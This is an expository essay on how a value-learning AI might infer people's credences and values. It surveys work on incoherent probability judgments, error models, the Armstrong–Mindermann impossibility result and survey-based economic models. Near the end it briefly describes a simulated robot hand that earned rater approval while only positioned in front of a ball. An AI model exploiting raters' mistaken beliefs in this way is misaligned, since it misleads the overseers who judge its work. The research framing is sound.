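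Lindley and colleagues also use a shortcut, which treats the forecaster as having estimated the chance of two wet days twice, directly as 0.2 and indirectly as 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. If each of her answers has error variance σ², the product has a variance of about (0.4² + 0.8²)σ² = 0.8σ². Weighting each estimate by its precision, which is one over its variance, gives 0.267, very close to the full solution. The combined estimate is 2.25 times as precise as her direct answer.

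If we trust one claim more than the others, we give its squared error more weight. Halving the typical size of an error quarters its variance, so the weight becomes four times as large.

| | Rain on day 1 | Rain on day 2 if day 1 is wet | Rain on both days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 0.400 | 0.800 | 0.200 |
| Equal trust | 0.347 | 0.776 | 0.269 |
| More trust in the 0.4 | 0.382 | 0.765 | 0.292 |
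| More trust in the 0.8 | 0.343 | 0.794 | 0.272 |
| More trust in the 0.2 | 0.304 | 0.762 | 0.232 |

If we trust the claims equally, the cancelled hike shows that u is above about 0.73. That bound ranges from 0.71 to 0.77, depending on which claim we trust most.

The statistician Leonard Savage complained that people can use probability theory to find that their opinions conflict, but not to decide which to give up. He thought people give up the opinions they are unsure of, but he knew no way to make "unsure" precise. Lindley and colleagues suggest asking people for a range around each probability and treating its width as a measure of the likely error.

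One man gave probabilities for five possible causes of his own death: cancer, heart disease, stroke, other natural causes, and unnatural causes such as accidents. His numbers added up to only 0.83, perhaps because the subject was unpleasant. If we trust each number equally, least squares divides the missing 0.17 evenly, adding 0.034 to each cause. His 0.08 for an unnatural death becomes 0.114, an increase of more than 40%. If we instead assume equal errors in log-odds, the larger probabilities absorb most of the correction and the 0.08 rises to only about 0.09. If an AI were trying to explain why he bought accident insurance, its explanation could depend on which scale it used.

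In another of their examples, an observer predicted who would win a Senate race and a House race. The observer gave probabilities for the four combinations of winners, for each race alone, and for each race given the result of the other. Each combination therefore had three estimates, one given directly and two found by multiplying the probability of one result by the probability of the other given that result. Reconciling the estimates changed the probability of one combination from 0.1 to 0.129, and Lindley and colleagues calculate that the new figure is 7.9 times as precise as the old one.

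How much precision is gained by reconciling contradictory probabilities depends on whether their errors are independent, which is doubtful. Suppose someone gives an energy crisis a probability of 0.7, but also says it is 0.5 if new methods of using solar energy appear and 0.8 if they don't, and thinks the two cases are equally likely. The conditional answers imply a probability of 0.65, and reconciling this with the direct answer gives 0.67. If the errors are independent, the reconciled estimate is three times as precise as the direct answer. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the estimate is still 0.67, but it is only one and a half times as precise. Someone answering several questions on one subject will probably think of the same things each time, so an AI that assumes independence may get a reasonable estimate but be far too confident in it.

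Lindley and colleagues also admit that in a single simple case it would be easier to reconcile the numbers by eye, and that the method becomes worthwhile only when one error model can serve for many problems. They ask why anyone who accepts that people are incoherent should assume the investigator is coherent. They answer that otherwise we would have to reconcile the investigator's opinions before using them, then the opinions of the person who reconciled them, and so on.

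### Measuring the size of a conflict

Least squares finds a coherent set but doesn't tell the AI whether the claims were close enough for the result to mean much. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, offer a way to measure this. For a stated probability q and a possible replacement p, one of their measures of dissimilarity is

f(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

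This is a version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It measures how much more surprised, on average, someone who gives the event probability q will be than someone who gives it the real probability, p. The AI adds up f over all the claims and looks for the coherent set of probabilities with the lowest total. Exactly one set has the lowest total, as long as some coherent set has a finite total. The lowest total, L*, measures the conflict between the claims, and it is 0 only if they were already coherent.

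The forecaster in the earlier example says 0.6 for rain when a question makes her think about the season and 0.9 when it makes her think about the clouds. Averaging the log-odds of two claims about the same event gives the probability that minimises the divergence, which is 0.79 here. The minimum divergence, L*, is 0.135. It is only 0.011 for Ann's claims of "0.7" for rain and "0.4" for no rain, which she could have produced by rounding.

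Hess and Levine cite a theorem by Predd and colleagues that gives L* a further meaning. Suppose we penalise each answer by −ln of the probability it gave to what happened. If it rains, the forecaster's answers of 0.6 and 0.9 receive a total penalty of 0.616, while answering about 0.79 twice would have received 0.481. If it stays dry, the penalties are 3.219 and 3.084. In both cases the reconciled answers' penalty is lower by 0.135, which is L*. Every proper scoring rule, meaning one that rewards people for stating what they believe, has a matching measure of dissimilarity. Using that measure to reconcile an incoherent set of answers guarantees a better score whatever happens.

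The theorem is an excellent reason for a forecaster to accept the correction. It is a much weaker reason for a value learner, because it concerns scores for predicting the weather and would hold even if nobody had ever had a credence of 0.79.

The choice of measure also affects the answer. If we swap p and q in the formula, the best replacement for 0.6 and 0.9 is their ordinary average, 0.75. Hess and Levine show that this version is right when each claim is a frequency observed in independent trials and is weighted by the number of trials. The original version gives extreme answers more influence and treats certainty as absolute. If Ben says he is certain that a shop is open and also certain that it is closed, every coherent set has an infinite total. An AI could avoid this by reading "certain" as 0.99.

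### Treating each claim as an observation

These methods start with exact numbers, but people also say things like "at least 60%" or "more likely than not". *Constraints as Data* (Jaeger, 2001) gives an example in which we overhear two strangers discussing an election for mayor. One says that Jones got at least 45% of the votes, the other says that Smith got at least 5%, and we gather that nobody else ran. Smith's share is therefore between 5% and 55%. The maximum entropy estimate is 50%, the most even split within those limits.

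Jaeger thinks this gives Smith far too much of the vote. If the candidates had tied, the strangers would be unlikely to have heard such different lower limits. They may have been repeating a partial count, with half the votes in and Jones well ahead, in which case a result like 90% for Jones and 10% for Smith is more plausible. Maximum entropy treats the constraints as knowledge, using them only to rule out possibilities. Jaeger instead treats them as data and chooses the result under which we would have been most likely to hear these claims.

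The same reasoning helps interpret what a person says. If Ann says that rain is "at least 60%" likely, the maximum-entropy estimate of her credence is exactly 0.6. But she would probably have said "60%" if she meant that, and would hardly have said "at least 60%" if she were nearly certain, so a credence around 0.7 seems more likely.

If we treat constraints as data, inconsistent claims need no special treatment. A model of how people come to make claims will include some chance that they make false ones, so contradictory claims are merely less probable than consistent ones. We can still look for the most likely explanation. For the same reason, the best explanation may conflict with some of the claims even when they are all consistent. The error model of Lindley and colleagues already treats exact probabilities this way. Jaeger extends the idea to any linear constraint, including comparisons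 such as "A is more likely than B".

The difficulty is knowing how people come to make their claims. Jaeger uses a mathematically convenient model of this process and proves that, with enough independent constraints, it leads to the true distribution even if the model is wrong. The proof's main condition is that the process works the same way whatever the truth is. Ann would break this condition if she avoided talking about probabilities that frightened her. Jaeger also points out that the theorem guarantees nothing for small samples. Ann is willing to give only a dozen answers, and they aren't independent.

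### Errors with a direction

Least squares assumes that errors are as likely to be too high as too low. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, argue that ordinary slips of memory produce errors that lean in a predictable direction. In their model, known as probability theory plus noise, a person judges the chance of rain by recalling past days and counting the wet ones. Each time she checks a memory, there is a small probability d that she misreads it and counts a wet day as dry or a dry day as wet. If a fraction p of the days were wet, her average answer is

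p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d = (1 − 2d)p + d.

Suppose that d is 0.1 and that 5 of the 100 days she recalls were wet. On average she recognises 4.5 of those and mistakes 9.5 of the 95 dry days for wet ones, so she counts 14 and reports her credence of 0.05 as 0.14. When an event is rare, she has many more chances to count it falsely than to miss it, and the reverse is true when it is common, so all her answers move towards 0.5.

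For a yes-or-no question, this is the same straight line as Zihlmann's mixture of a credence with a default of 1/2, with α = 2d. With four options, Zihlmann's default falls to 1/4, but misread memories still pull each answer towards 1/2.

Costello and Watts assume that every kind of event has the same d, including combinations such as "rain and wind". This makes it possible to separate the noise from the credences. Here is what a person with d = 0.1 would say on average:

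| | Credence | Average report |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Wind | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Rain and wind | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Wind but no rain | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Rain or wind, or both | 0.60 | 0.58 |

Coherence requires that the credence in rain, plus the credence in wind, minus the credence in "rain and wind", minus the credence in "rain or wind", equals 0. The reports also satisfy this, because 0.42 + 0.34 − 0.18 − 0.58 = 0. Each report includes an extra d, which cancels because two reports are added and two are subtracted. Coherence also requires that the credence in rain, plus the credence in "wind but no rain", minus the credence in "rain or wind", equals 0, but the reports give 0.42 + 0.26 − 0.58 = 0.10, which is d. In general, if a sum of credences must equal 0, the same sum of average reports equals d times the number of plus signs minus the number of minus signs, counting the first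 term as having a plus sign.

Once we know d, we can recover the credence from the average report:

p = (average report − d)/(1 − 2d).

For rain, this gives (0.42 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.4. Least squares would do worse here. It would divide the excess of 0.10 equally among the three reports used to find d, giving 0.39 for rain, 0.23 for "wind but no rain" and 0.61 for "rain or wind". These numbers are coherent, but none matches the person's credences.

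Like Zihlmann's correction, the formula works on averages and can turn a single low answer into a negative credence. An AI should instead use (1 − 2d)p + d as the centre of an error model and combine that model with a prior over credences from 0 to 1.

Costello and Watts tested the model with questions about the weather in Ireland. In one experiment, 83 people judged 12 pairs of weather events, and the sum in which the noise should cancel averaged 0.66 on a 100-point scale. Yet in 49% of cases, the same people broke the laws of probability by giving a combination such as "cloudy and cold" a higher probability than one of its parts. Rules of thumb unrelated to probability theory seem unlikely to produce errors that cancel this closely.

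The evidence from a second experiment, with 66 people, is more mixed than it looks. Costello and Watts report that two sums that should each have averaged 0 averaged −0.01 together, but separately they averaged −3.90 and 3.82. With 594 values of each, chance alone would rarely produce gaps that large if the values were independent. Some of the other agreement between the model and the data is automatic. For example, the model predicts that one sum will equal 2d, but that sum is the total of two others that should each equal d, so it must match if they do.

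The estimates of d for individuals are more useful to an AI trying to understand one person. People whose sums gave a higher d also made more errors with "and" (a correlation of 0.57), as we would expect if memory noise caused the errors.

The Bayesian sampler of Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, cited in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024), predicts the same average reports for a different reason. In this account, people imagine a few cases and count them without misreading any. Because a small sample can mislead, they adjust the result towards 0.5, as if they had also seen a few cases of each kind. Someone who imagines eight days and adds one wet day and one dry day will report (8p + 1)/10 on average, which is again 0.14 when p is 0.05.

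The two models predict different amounts of variation when we ask the same question repeatedly. In the noise model, misread memories cause the same amount of variation at every probability. In the sampler, answers vary more than twice as much when p is 0.5 as when it is 0.05, because someone who imagines eight days will usually find no examples of a rare event. The models also differ on conditional probabilities, such as the chance of wind given rain, which the original noise model doesn't cover. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater compared the sampler with a later version of the noise model that does, and found that the sampler predicted people's average answers better. Which model best fitted the spread of an individual's answers depended on how many cases the researchers assumed people imagine.

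For a value learner, the important difference is which number counts as the person's credence. If someone deliberately adjusts 0.05 to 0.14 because she has little to go on, then 0.14 is her considered opinion and she will probably act on it, so converting it back to 0.05 would be a mistake. Even errors in reading memory may affect choices as well as reports, since a person deciding whether to take an umbrella consults the same memories she would use to estimate the chance of rain. Costello and Watts mention experiments in which people bet on events instead of stating probabilities, and the error of treating "A and B" as more likely than A alone became less common but did not disappear. An AI should therefore invert the formula only if it has reason to think that the noise affects the person's reports but not her choices.

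### Are coherent people more accurate?

An AI might also use coherence to decide whose answers to rely on. *The Wisdom of the Coherent* (Collins, Mandel and colleagues, 2023) tested this on groups of judges. In one task, 58 students rated the probability of related statements on 60 topics, for example that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one or the other was. The researchers gave students less weight the further their answers were from the nearest coherent set. Under one of the paper's formulas, a student who says 0.4 for Armstrong, 0.3 for Aldrin and 0.9 for either gets about a third of the weight of a perfectly coherent student.

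In the best case, weighting reduced the average error by 21.4% compared with counting everyone equally. In a second task, 2,858 people had to work out probabilities from figures they were given, and the best reduction was 38.0%. The researchers reconciled everyone's answers before averaging them, so these gains came from the weights alone. The larger gain in the second task is not very surprising, because the correct answers followed from Bayes' rule, and people who applied it properly would be both coherent and accurate.

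Coherence was a much weaker guide when Collins and colleagues measured it on other questions. In the general-knowledge task, weights based on a student's answers on the other 59 topics helped a little if the related statements were far apart in the survey, and hardly at all if they were next to each other. An AI can therefore infer very little about the quality of Ann's answers about medicine from her coherent answers about the weather.

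Spacing the statements out also made the weights more effective when the researchers based them on answers about the topic in question. People who know that Armstrong was first will give matching answers an hour apart without trying, but people who are guessing have to remember what they said. However, people can be coherent without knowing the answer. Someone who is certain of the wrong astronaut will be coherent, for example. Four participants in the second task answered 0.5 to everything, which happened to be coherent, so the weighting gave them a large influence.

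All these results concern whether reported probabilities are accurate, not whether they match what the speaker believes. A student who sincerely says he is certain that Aldrin was first on the moon is wrong about the landing, but he has reported his own belief correctly.

### When the beliefs themselves conflict

Least squares, as Lindley and colleagues use it, assumes that a coherent set of credences underlies the conflicting answers. If the person's beliefs are themselves incoherent, the reconciled credences are not ones the person holds.

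The forecaster who thinks about the season at some times and the clouds at others shows how this can go wrong. Let u now be her utility for being dry but carrying an umbrella. One morning she is thinking about the season, her credence in rain is 0.6, and she leaves the umbrella at home, so u is below 0.4. On a similar morning she is thinking about the clouds, her credence is 0.9, and she takes it, so u is above 0.1. Both choices make sense if u is, say, 0.35. But if an AI reconciles 0.6 and 0.9 to 0.79 and uses that for both mornings, the first choice implies that u is below 0.21 and the second that it is above 0.21. The AI has to conclude that her values changed between the two mornings, or that u is almost exactly 0.21 and she chose more or less at random.

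The two-day hike raises the same problem. If the forecaster cancelled it because the figure of 0.2 came to mind, u is above 0.8, and using the reconciled 0.269 would understate what her choice revealed. The reconciled figure would be better if all three of her answers were imperfect readings of one credence. Her answers alone can't show which is true, although the size of the conflict is a clue. Hess and Levine suggest that a large L* in a language model may mean that the model has no beliefs about the claims, or that the method of extracting them failed. The same caution seems reasonable with people. When L* is 0.011, rounding is enough to explain the conflict. When it is 0.135, the AI should consider that the person may think about the subject in two ways, and try to find out which one they used for each choice.

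A natural reply to the objection is to show people the conflict and let them resolve it. Lindley and colleagues accept that this will often be possible, but they think a formal model is still useful for working out what information the repair requires. The forecaster could raise her 0.2 to 0.32, or lower her 0.4 to 0.25, since 0.25 × 0.8 is 0.2. She could also explain that by "rain on both days" she meant rain from morning to night, in which case her answers never conflicted. Whatever she chooses, the resulting beliefs will be her own, unlike the output of least squares.

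But the revised probabilities will be new beliefs. If she raises her 0.2 to 0.32 after seeing the multiplication, the AI can use 0.32 to help her plan the next hike. It should still use 0.2 to explain the hike she cancelled, if she acted on that figure.

Her revision is also weak evidence about which answer was wrong. Someone who sees "0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32" next to her own "0.2" may change the 0.2 just because it looks like the mistake. Once she knows the AI is checking, she may also make her later answers consistent regardless of what she believes, as the students could when the statements about Armstrong and Aldrin were side by side. The AI would do better to collect all the answers first, raise only the conflicts that could change what it does for her, and ask which number, if any, she had in mind when she cancelled the hike.

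## Inferring values from choices and stated beliefs

Eva pays 300 to insure her house against a flood that would cost her 10,000, and 300 is the most she would have paid. If she thinks the chance of a flood is 1%, her expected loss is 100, so she was willing to pay three times that and looks strongly averse to risk. If she thinks the chance is 3%, her expected loss is 300 and she looks neutral. Write r for the most she would pay divided by her expected loss. If her credence in a flood is π,

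r = 300/(10,000 × π) = 0.03/π.

When r is 1, the harm is proportional to the money, so losing 10,000 is about 33 times as bad for her as losing 300. When r is 3, it is 100 times as bad, perhaps because she has no savings.

An AI needs to know which is right before it can buy insurance for her. Suppose a second policy costs 400 and covers a different loss of 10,000, which Eva and the AI both think has a 2% chance of happening. The expected loss is 200, so the policy is worth buying only if r is above 2. The AI should buy the policy if Eva's credence in a flood was 1% and turn it down if her credence was 3%. The AI asks Eva what her credence was, and she says "3%".

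### How far to trust the 3%

If the AI takes her answer at face value, r equals 1. Suppose instead that it allows for error by treating her credence as normally distributed in log-odds around her answer, with a standard deviation of 0.7. Then there is about a two-thirds chance that her credence was between 1.5% and 5.9%, which puts r between 2.0 and 0.5. The AI can't tell whether she dislikes or likes risk, and there is a 16% chance that she would want the second policy.

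The uncertainty can also change which choice the AI should make. If her credence is below 3%, r rises by more than it would fall for an equally large error in the other direction, so the average r is 1.27 even though the middle value is 1. If the second policy cost 240, it would be worth buying whenever r is above 1.2. An AI that assumed exactly 3% would turn it down, while one that averaged over her possible credences would buy it.

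Errors that consistently lean one way distort the inference more. In Costello and Watts's memory model, someone who misreads 2% of her memories will report a credence of 1% as about 3%, which is enough to account for the whole difference between the two readings of Eva. In Suleymanov's model, with the λ fitted to the Berkeley students, a stated 3% comes from a credence of about 0.6%, and r is 4.7. Correcting for either error implies that she is more averse to risk than her answer suggests. But if the same noise affected her when she was deciding whether to insure, she acted on something close to 3%, and the AI shouldn't correct her answer.

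Her purchase is also evidence about her report. Suppose the AI considers only credences of 1% and 3%, thinks them equally likely to begin with, and thinks she is three times as likely to say "3%" if her credence is 3% than if it is 1%. Suppose it also thinks that people with an r of 1 are four times as common as people with an r of 3. Her top price of 300 implies either a credence of 3% and an r of 1, or a credence of 1% and an r of 3. The odds are therefore 3 × 4 = 12 to 1 in favour of 3%, a probability of 92%. This is ordinary Bayesian reasoning, but the factor of four comes from the AI's opinion about what people usually want. If the AI relied heavily on that opinion, it would conclude that every customer has typical preferences.

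### Why behaviour cannot separate values from faults in reasoning

A third explanation of Eva's purchase comes from prospect theory, a rival to expected utility theory that allows for people who give small probabilities too much weight. Eva may believe that the chance is 1% and be neutral about risk, but treat a 1% chance as if it were 3%. In that case the purchase was a mistake by her own standards, and the AI shouldn't repeat it.

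In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017; conference version 2018), Armstrong and Mindermann proved a general version of this problem. They describe a person by a reward function R, which scores actions by how much she values them, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and includes all her biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) fits if p(R) is what she does. They assume the AI already knows what she would do in every situation, so watching her for longer can't help.

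Without further assumptions, every reward function R fits Eva's behaviour, because there is a planner that produces that behaviour regardless of R. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues about regret, which is how much worse the AI does for Eva than the best it could have done. Whatever the AI does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible.

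The usual remedy for having too many explanations is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. They then show that some absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits:

- Eva gets a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
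- She wants nothing, and her planner produces her behaviour regardless.
- She gets −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

The proof compares description lengths. A short instruction ("apply the planner to the reward function") turns any pair that fits into Eva's behaviour, so describing her behaviour takes at most slightly more than describing the pair. Another short instruction turns her behaviour into each absurd pair. The description of an absurd pair is therefore at most slightly longer than that of the shortest pair that fits.

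Any explanation of a person's choices fits equally well if both their goals and their way of choosing are reversed. If Eva wants to keep her money and chooses well, a version of her who wants to lose it and always chooses as badly as possible would do exactly the same things. Reversing both takes only two minus signs in code, so an AI can't use simplicity to decide whether to protect her savings or get rid of them.

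Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. They don't prove it, because a proof would require an exact definition of "sensible". One of their reasons is that a sensible explanation must include the size of every bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to include how large the effect was and why it was stronger for chocolate than for wine. Under a standard simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's weight, so a sensible explanation only 50 bits longer than an absurd one would start with odds of about a quadrillion to one against it.

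The result depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the few operations they need are short in any reasonable language. Counting running time as well as length doesn't help much. Even if the conjecture is false, it seems to me that the proof leaves simplicity alone with very little power to identify the sensible explanation, because the explanation with two minus signs is just as simple.

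People can still judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions. An AI can't deduce them from observations, so someone has to build them in.

### Is trusting a stated credence a normative assumption?

In an example from the paper's appendix, Alice is playing poker with Bob and holds a very strong hand, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens. That is unlikely from the cards alone, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and expect to win because of the cards, or she may have the exact opposite reward function, wanting to flatter Bob by letting him win, and expect to lose because of his confidence. Her stated probability that Bob has the tens could help distinguish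 the two explanations.

We could infer what Alice wants by asking how likely she is to win, if we assume that her answer expresses the confidence that led her to call. On that assumption, "95%" means she wants the money, and "10%" means she wants Bob to have it. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking at her algorithm instead, where we might find a variable for her chance of winning. They warn that this requires a similar assumption, that the variable means what its name suggests.

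This assumption looks normative in their sense. Speaking is something people do, so the theorem covers what Eva says as well as what she buys. She might believe 3%, report it accurately and be neutral about risk, or she might believe 1%, inflate it to 3% whenever anyone asks, and be strongly averse to risk. Even if the AI knew everything she would ever say and do, both accounts could still fit. To tell these apart, we could see whether she would pay 300 to insure against a loss that depends on a spinner with a 1% chance, but we would be assuming that she believes what we tell her about the spinner and feels the same about floods and spinners.

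On the other hand, a claim about how Eva's words relate to her confidence doesn't imply anything about what is good for her or what she ought to want. If credences are real psychological states, the claim is factual, and evidence from outside her behaviour could bear on it, including evidence about how her brain produces both the answer and the purchase. The claim looks most like a convention if credences are posits, because there may then be no further fact about which explanation is right. I would call it a normative assumption in the technical sense, because behaviour alone can't establish it, but I expect it to be much easier to test than an assumption about her values.

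Trusting reported probabilities may not require weaker assumptions than the alternatives, which is also a matter of dispute. One alternative is to assume that people's beliefs are accurate. Neither assumption implies the other, but trusting reports at least allows people to be wrong about floods, and some false reports show up as contradictory answers. Another alternative is to ask Eva directly how much she dislikes risk. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's assessments of their own values change with details as trivial as question order, and that people often fail to notice their own biases. They take this as a reason not to rely on a person's view of her own rationality. Asking for a credence is narrower, although the wording and grouping of questions affect those answers too.

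Trusting reports also achieves less than rival approaches sometimes appear to, because the AI still needs an assumption about how people turn beliefs and values into choices. Even if Eva's credence is certainly 3%, she may want to keep her money and choose well, or want to lose it and choose badly. If her credence is certainly 1%, she may be averse to risk or give small chances too much weight. For everyday decisions, it is probably good enough to assume that people usually do what they think will turn out best for them. Also assuming that their reports match their beliefs roughly seems a smaller step than assuming that their beliefs are roughly accurate. I am less sure about very small probabilities. If official figures put the chance of a flood at 1% and Eva has read them, that figure may be closer to the belief she acted on than the 3% she reports.

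### Surveyed probabilities in economic models

Economists argued for collecting credences because they had the same problem and had mostly solved it by assumption. They usually see one choice from each of many people, and infer what those people want by assuming they have "rational expectations", meaning that they know the actual probabilities. Manski thinks this is often extremely implausible. People have to learn probabilities from limited data, just as economists do, and economists disagree about the answers. Expected utility theory doesn't imply rational expectations either, because its standard axioms require a person to have probabilities but don't require them to be correct.

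Studies of education show how freely researchers could choose their assumptions about what students believe. One study assumed that students choosing a subject expect to earn the average income of earlier students who chose it. Another assumed that students know how income depends on their sex, ability and military service. A third, by Manski and Wise, assumed that students judge a college by comparing their test scores with the average there.

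The choice among these assumptions can reverse the conclusion. Suppose college adds 20,000 a year to the income of high-ability students and nothing to the income of others, but students ignore their ability and all expect to gain 10,000. Even if they care about money, both groups will enrol at the same rate. A researcher who assumes that students know how much they will each gain will see that those who gain 20,000 are no more likely to enrol than those who gain nothing, and conclude that students don't care about money. Manski found that this can happen in a simple model of schooling.

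His alternative is to ask people for their probabilities and put the answers into the model of choice. In a simple version, the utility of an option is

U = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + unobserved tastes,

where each q is the person's stated probability of an outcome if she chooses that option, and each w is how much she values the outcome. The researcher looks for the weights that make people's actual choices most likely. The weights are the values and the survey supplies the beliefs.

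Delavande (2008), in *Pill, Patch, or Shot?*, used this approach to study contraception, combining women's choices with the probabilities they gave for outcomes such as pregnancy and sexually transmitted disease. Effectiveness, protection against disease and a partner's disapproval were among the factors that mattered most to their choices. She calls the survey data essential for separating preferences from beliefs. In a discussion paper with almost the same title, *Pill, Patch or Shot?*, she reported that the women's expectations were accurate on average but varied widely between women.

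Even if people's beliefs are right on average, a researcher who assumes that each person's belief is right can infer the wrong values. Suppose Eva believes the chance of a flood is 3%, her neighbour believes it is 1%, and each would pay at most 300. If the actual chance is 2%, their beliefs are right on average. A researcher who used 2% for both would infer that r is 1.5 for each, but it is 1 for Eva and 3 for her neighbour.

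In *Subjective Expectations and Demands for Contraception*, Miller, de Paula and Valente estimated a similar model using probabilities reported by women in Mozambique. A quarter of married women of fertile age in sub-Saharan Africa say they don't want a pregnancy but use no contraception. This could look like a weak preference against pregnancy or a strong dislike of the methods, but the inference also depends on the women's beliefs. Suppose a method reduces the chance of pregnancy over a year from 80% to 10%, and a woman who knows this doesn't use it. Its drawbacks must be at least 0.7 times as bad for her as a pregnancy. If she instead thinks her chance of pregnancy without it is only 30%, the drawbacks need only be 0.2 times as bad.

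Miller and colleagues estimate that removing all supply problems would increase contraceptive use only modestly. Correcting women's beliefs about the risk of pregnancy could increase it considerably, as could greater approval from their partners. A model that assumed women's beliefs were accurate couldn't have predicted any effect from correcting them.

These models need stated probabilities to match credences closely enough. Random errors in the stated probabilities will make people seem to care less about pregnancy or income than they do. If the credences have a variance of 1 and the errors a variance of 0.5, an ordinary linear regression on the stated probabilities will give only 1/(1 + 0.5), or two-thirds, of the true weight. Asking each person twice can help estimate the size of the errors, but only if the second answer isn't just a memory of the first. Manski also notes that predicting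 people's choices in a new situation may require knowing what they would come to believe there, which a survey about their present situation doesn't measure.

### Inferring beliefs from behaviour

In much of the AI work on inferring values, researchers don't ask the person anything. For the restaurant map, Evans and colleagues used a program that searches over possible agents, each with its own beliefs, utilities, degree of randomness and tendency to give in to temptation. The program gives more probability to actions with higher expected utility, and starts by treating all parameter values within set limits as equally likely.

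In one test, an agent ate at a donut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. The program still gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, because the agent had taken a long route there that avoided temptation. Of 50 people who saw the same routes, 54% agreed. When the researchers removed temptation from the model, the program inferred that the agent preferred donuts and attributed the café trip to chance. The program can separate values from faults because its designers chose which faults to consider, and that choice is a normative assumption.

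Applied to Eva's flood insurance, such a program would find that every combination with r × π = 0.03 fits equally well, so its starting assumptions would determine which combinations it considered more likely. If it began by treating all credences up to 10% and all values of r up to 5 as equally likely, it would give a 33% chance that r is above 2. If it considered credences only up to 5%, the chance would be 43%. Because this difference comes from the assumptions and not from any evidence about Eva, a report from her would be very useful even if it were inaccurate.

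*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) avoids this problem by assuming that the learner can work out the probability behind each decision. In one example, an emergency doctor must decide whether to treat patients for a heart attack. The best policy is to treat anyone whose probability of a heart attack is at least c, where c depends on how bad it is to treat a healthy patient compared with missing a sick one. If a test always made the diagnosis certain, every sensible doctor would make the same decisions, and nobody could learn c by watching them. When the diagnosis is uncertain, doctors with different values treat different patients, so an observer can learn about c from their decisions.

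They prove that, to find c to within ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough to observe

ln(2/δ)/(ρε)

decisions, where ρ (the Greek letter rho) measures how common cases near the threshold are. If the patients' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, ρ is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If cases near the threshold are only a fifth as common, it takes 369. They also prove that no method can do much better in general.

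The same method would work for Eva if she considered many possible losses of 10,000, each with a policy costing 300. If she bought insurance whenever the chance of a loss was above 1%, r would be 3, and if she bought it only above 3%, r would be 1. But the learner would be using its own probabilities. If Eva believed that every loss was three times as likely as it is, she would start buying at 1% even though she was neutral about risk.

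Laidlaw and Russell allow for one kind of mismatch. A busy doctor might look only at blood pressure and heart rate. If the learner knows this, it can calculate the probability from those measurements alone and still find c. If it doesn't know which measurements the doctor uses, it can sometimes find both c and the measurements, but the number of decisions required by their result grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. Both results assume the doctor makes the best possible use of the evidence she considers, so they don't cover someone who misreads it.

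We could plot Eva's decisions against her stated probabilities instead of the AI's. Suppose she always reports 1% as 3% and buys insurance whenever her credence is at least 1%. The plot will show her buying whenever she says 3% or more, so the AI will predict her purchases perfectly from her reports. But it will conclude that r is 1 when it is 3. If it then uses its own accurate probabilities to choose insurance for her, it will turn down a 300 policy against a 2% risk, even though she would gladly have bought that policy. A later section discusses how well stated probabilities predict what people do.

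### Beliefs behind human feedback

Dandekar and colleagues tested whether people's beliefs about an AI affect how they compare its outputs when training it. They first released the study in 2025 and published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. The figures here are from the 2025 version. They recruited 259 people online and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group watched a video of a simulated self-driving car obeying the law and overtaking safely, another watched the car drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither video.

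Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. In both clips of a pair, the car followed the same road legally, but in one it drove faster, in a way that would be dangerous if it made a mistake, and in the other it drove more cautiously. After removing people who failed attention checks and balancing the groups, the researchers had 46 people in each group. Those who had seen the crash chose the cautious clip more often than those who had seen the safe driving (p = 0.015), although the effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31 on a scale from −1 to 1. Neither group differed significantly from the control group.

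The difference is probably real, but the study gives only a rough idea of its size. The analysis left out 121 of the 259 participants and used only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence. The videos may also have changed more than beliefs, because watching a crash may make people care more about safety, whatever they think of the car. To check what participants believed, the researchers had a language model rate their written comments on the car's driving. They didn't ask participants for a probability, such as the chance that the car would crash on the faster route. Doing so would have made it easier to tell a change in belief from a change in values.

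Dandekar and colleagues also simulated how a rater's false beliefs affect what an AI learns. The AI moved around a grid with a goal and some cliffs, and acted at random on a fixed fraction of its moves. A simulated rater compared routes using its own, sometimes wrong, belief about that fraction. When the AI acted at random half the time, its average score was −7.36 if the rater knew this and −8.45 if the rater thought it never did. But accurate beliefs weren't always best. When the AI acted at random on 10% of its moves, it scored 3.11 with a rater who thought it never did and only 1.47 with one who knew the truth. For simple cases, they prove that an error of δ in the rater's estimate of an action's value lowers the AI's score by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is how much the AI values a reward one step later compared with now. If γ is 0.9, this limit is ten times the error.

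Some researchers recommend telling raters what the AI can and can't do. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) instead proposes leaving the raters' beliefs alone and taking them into account when interpreting feedback. In one example, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, and raters watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. If the AI takes into account that the raters thought they saw a successful grasp, it can infer that they value grasping.

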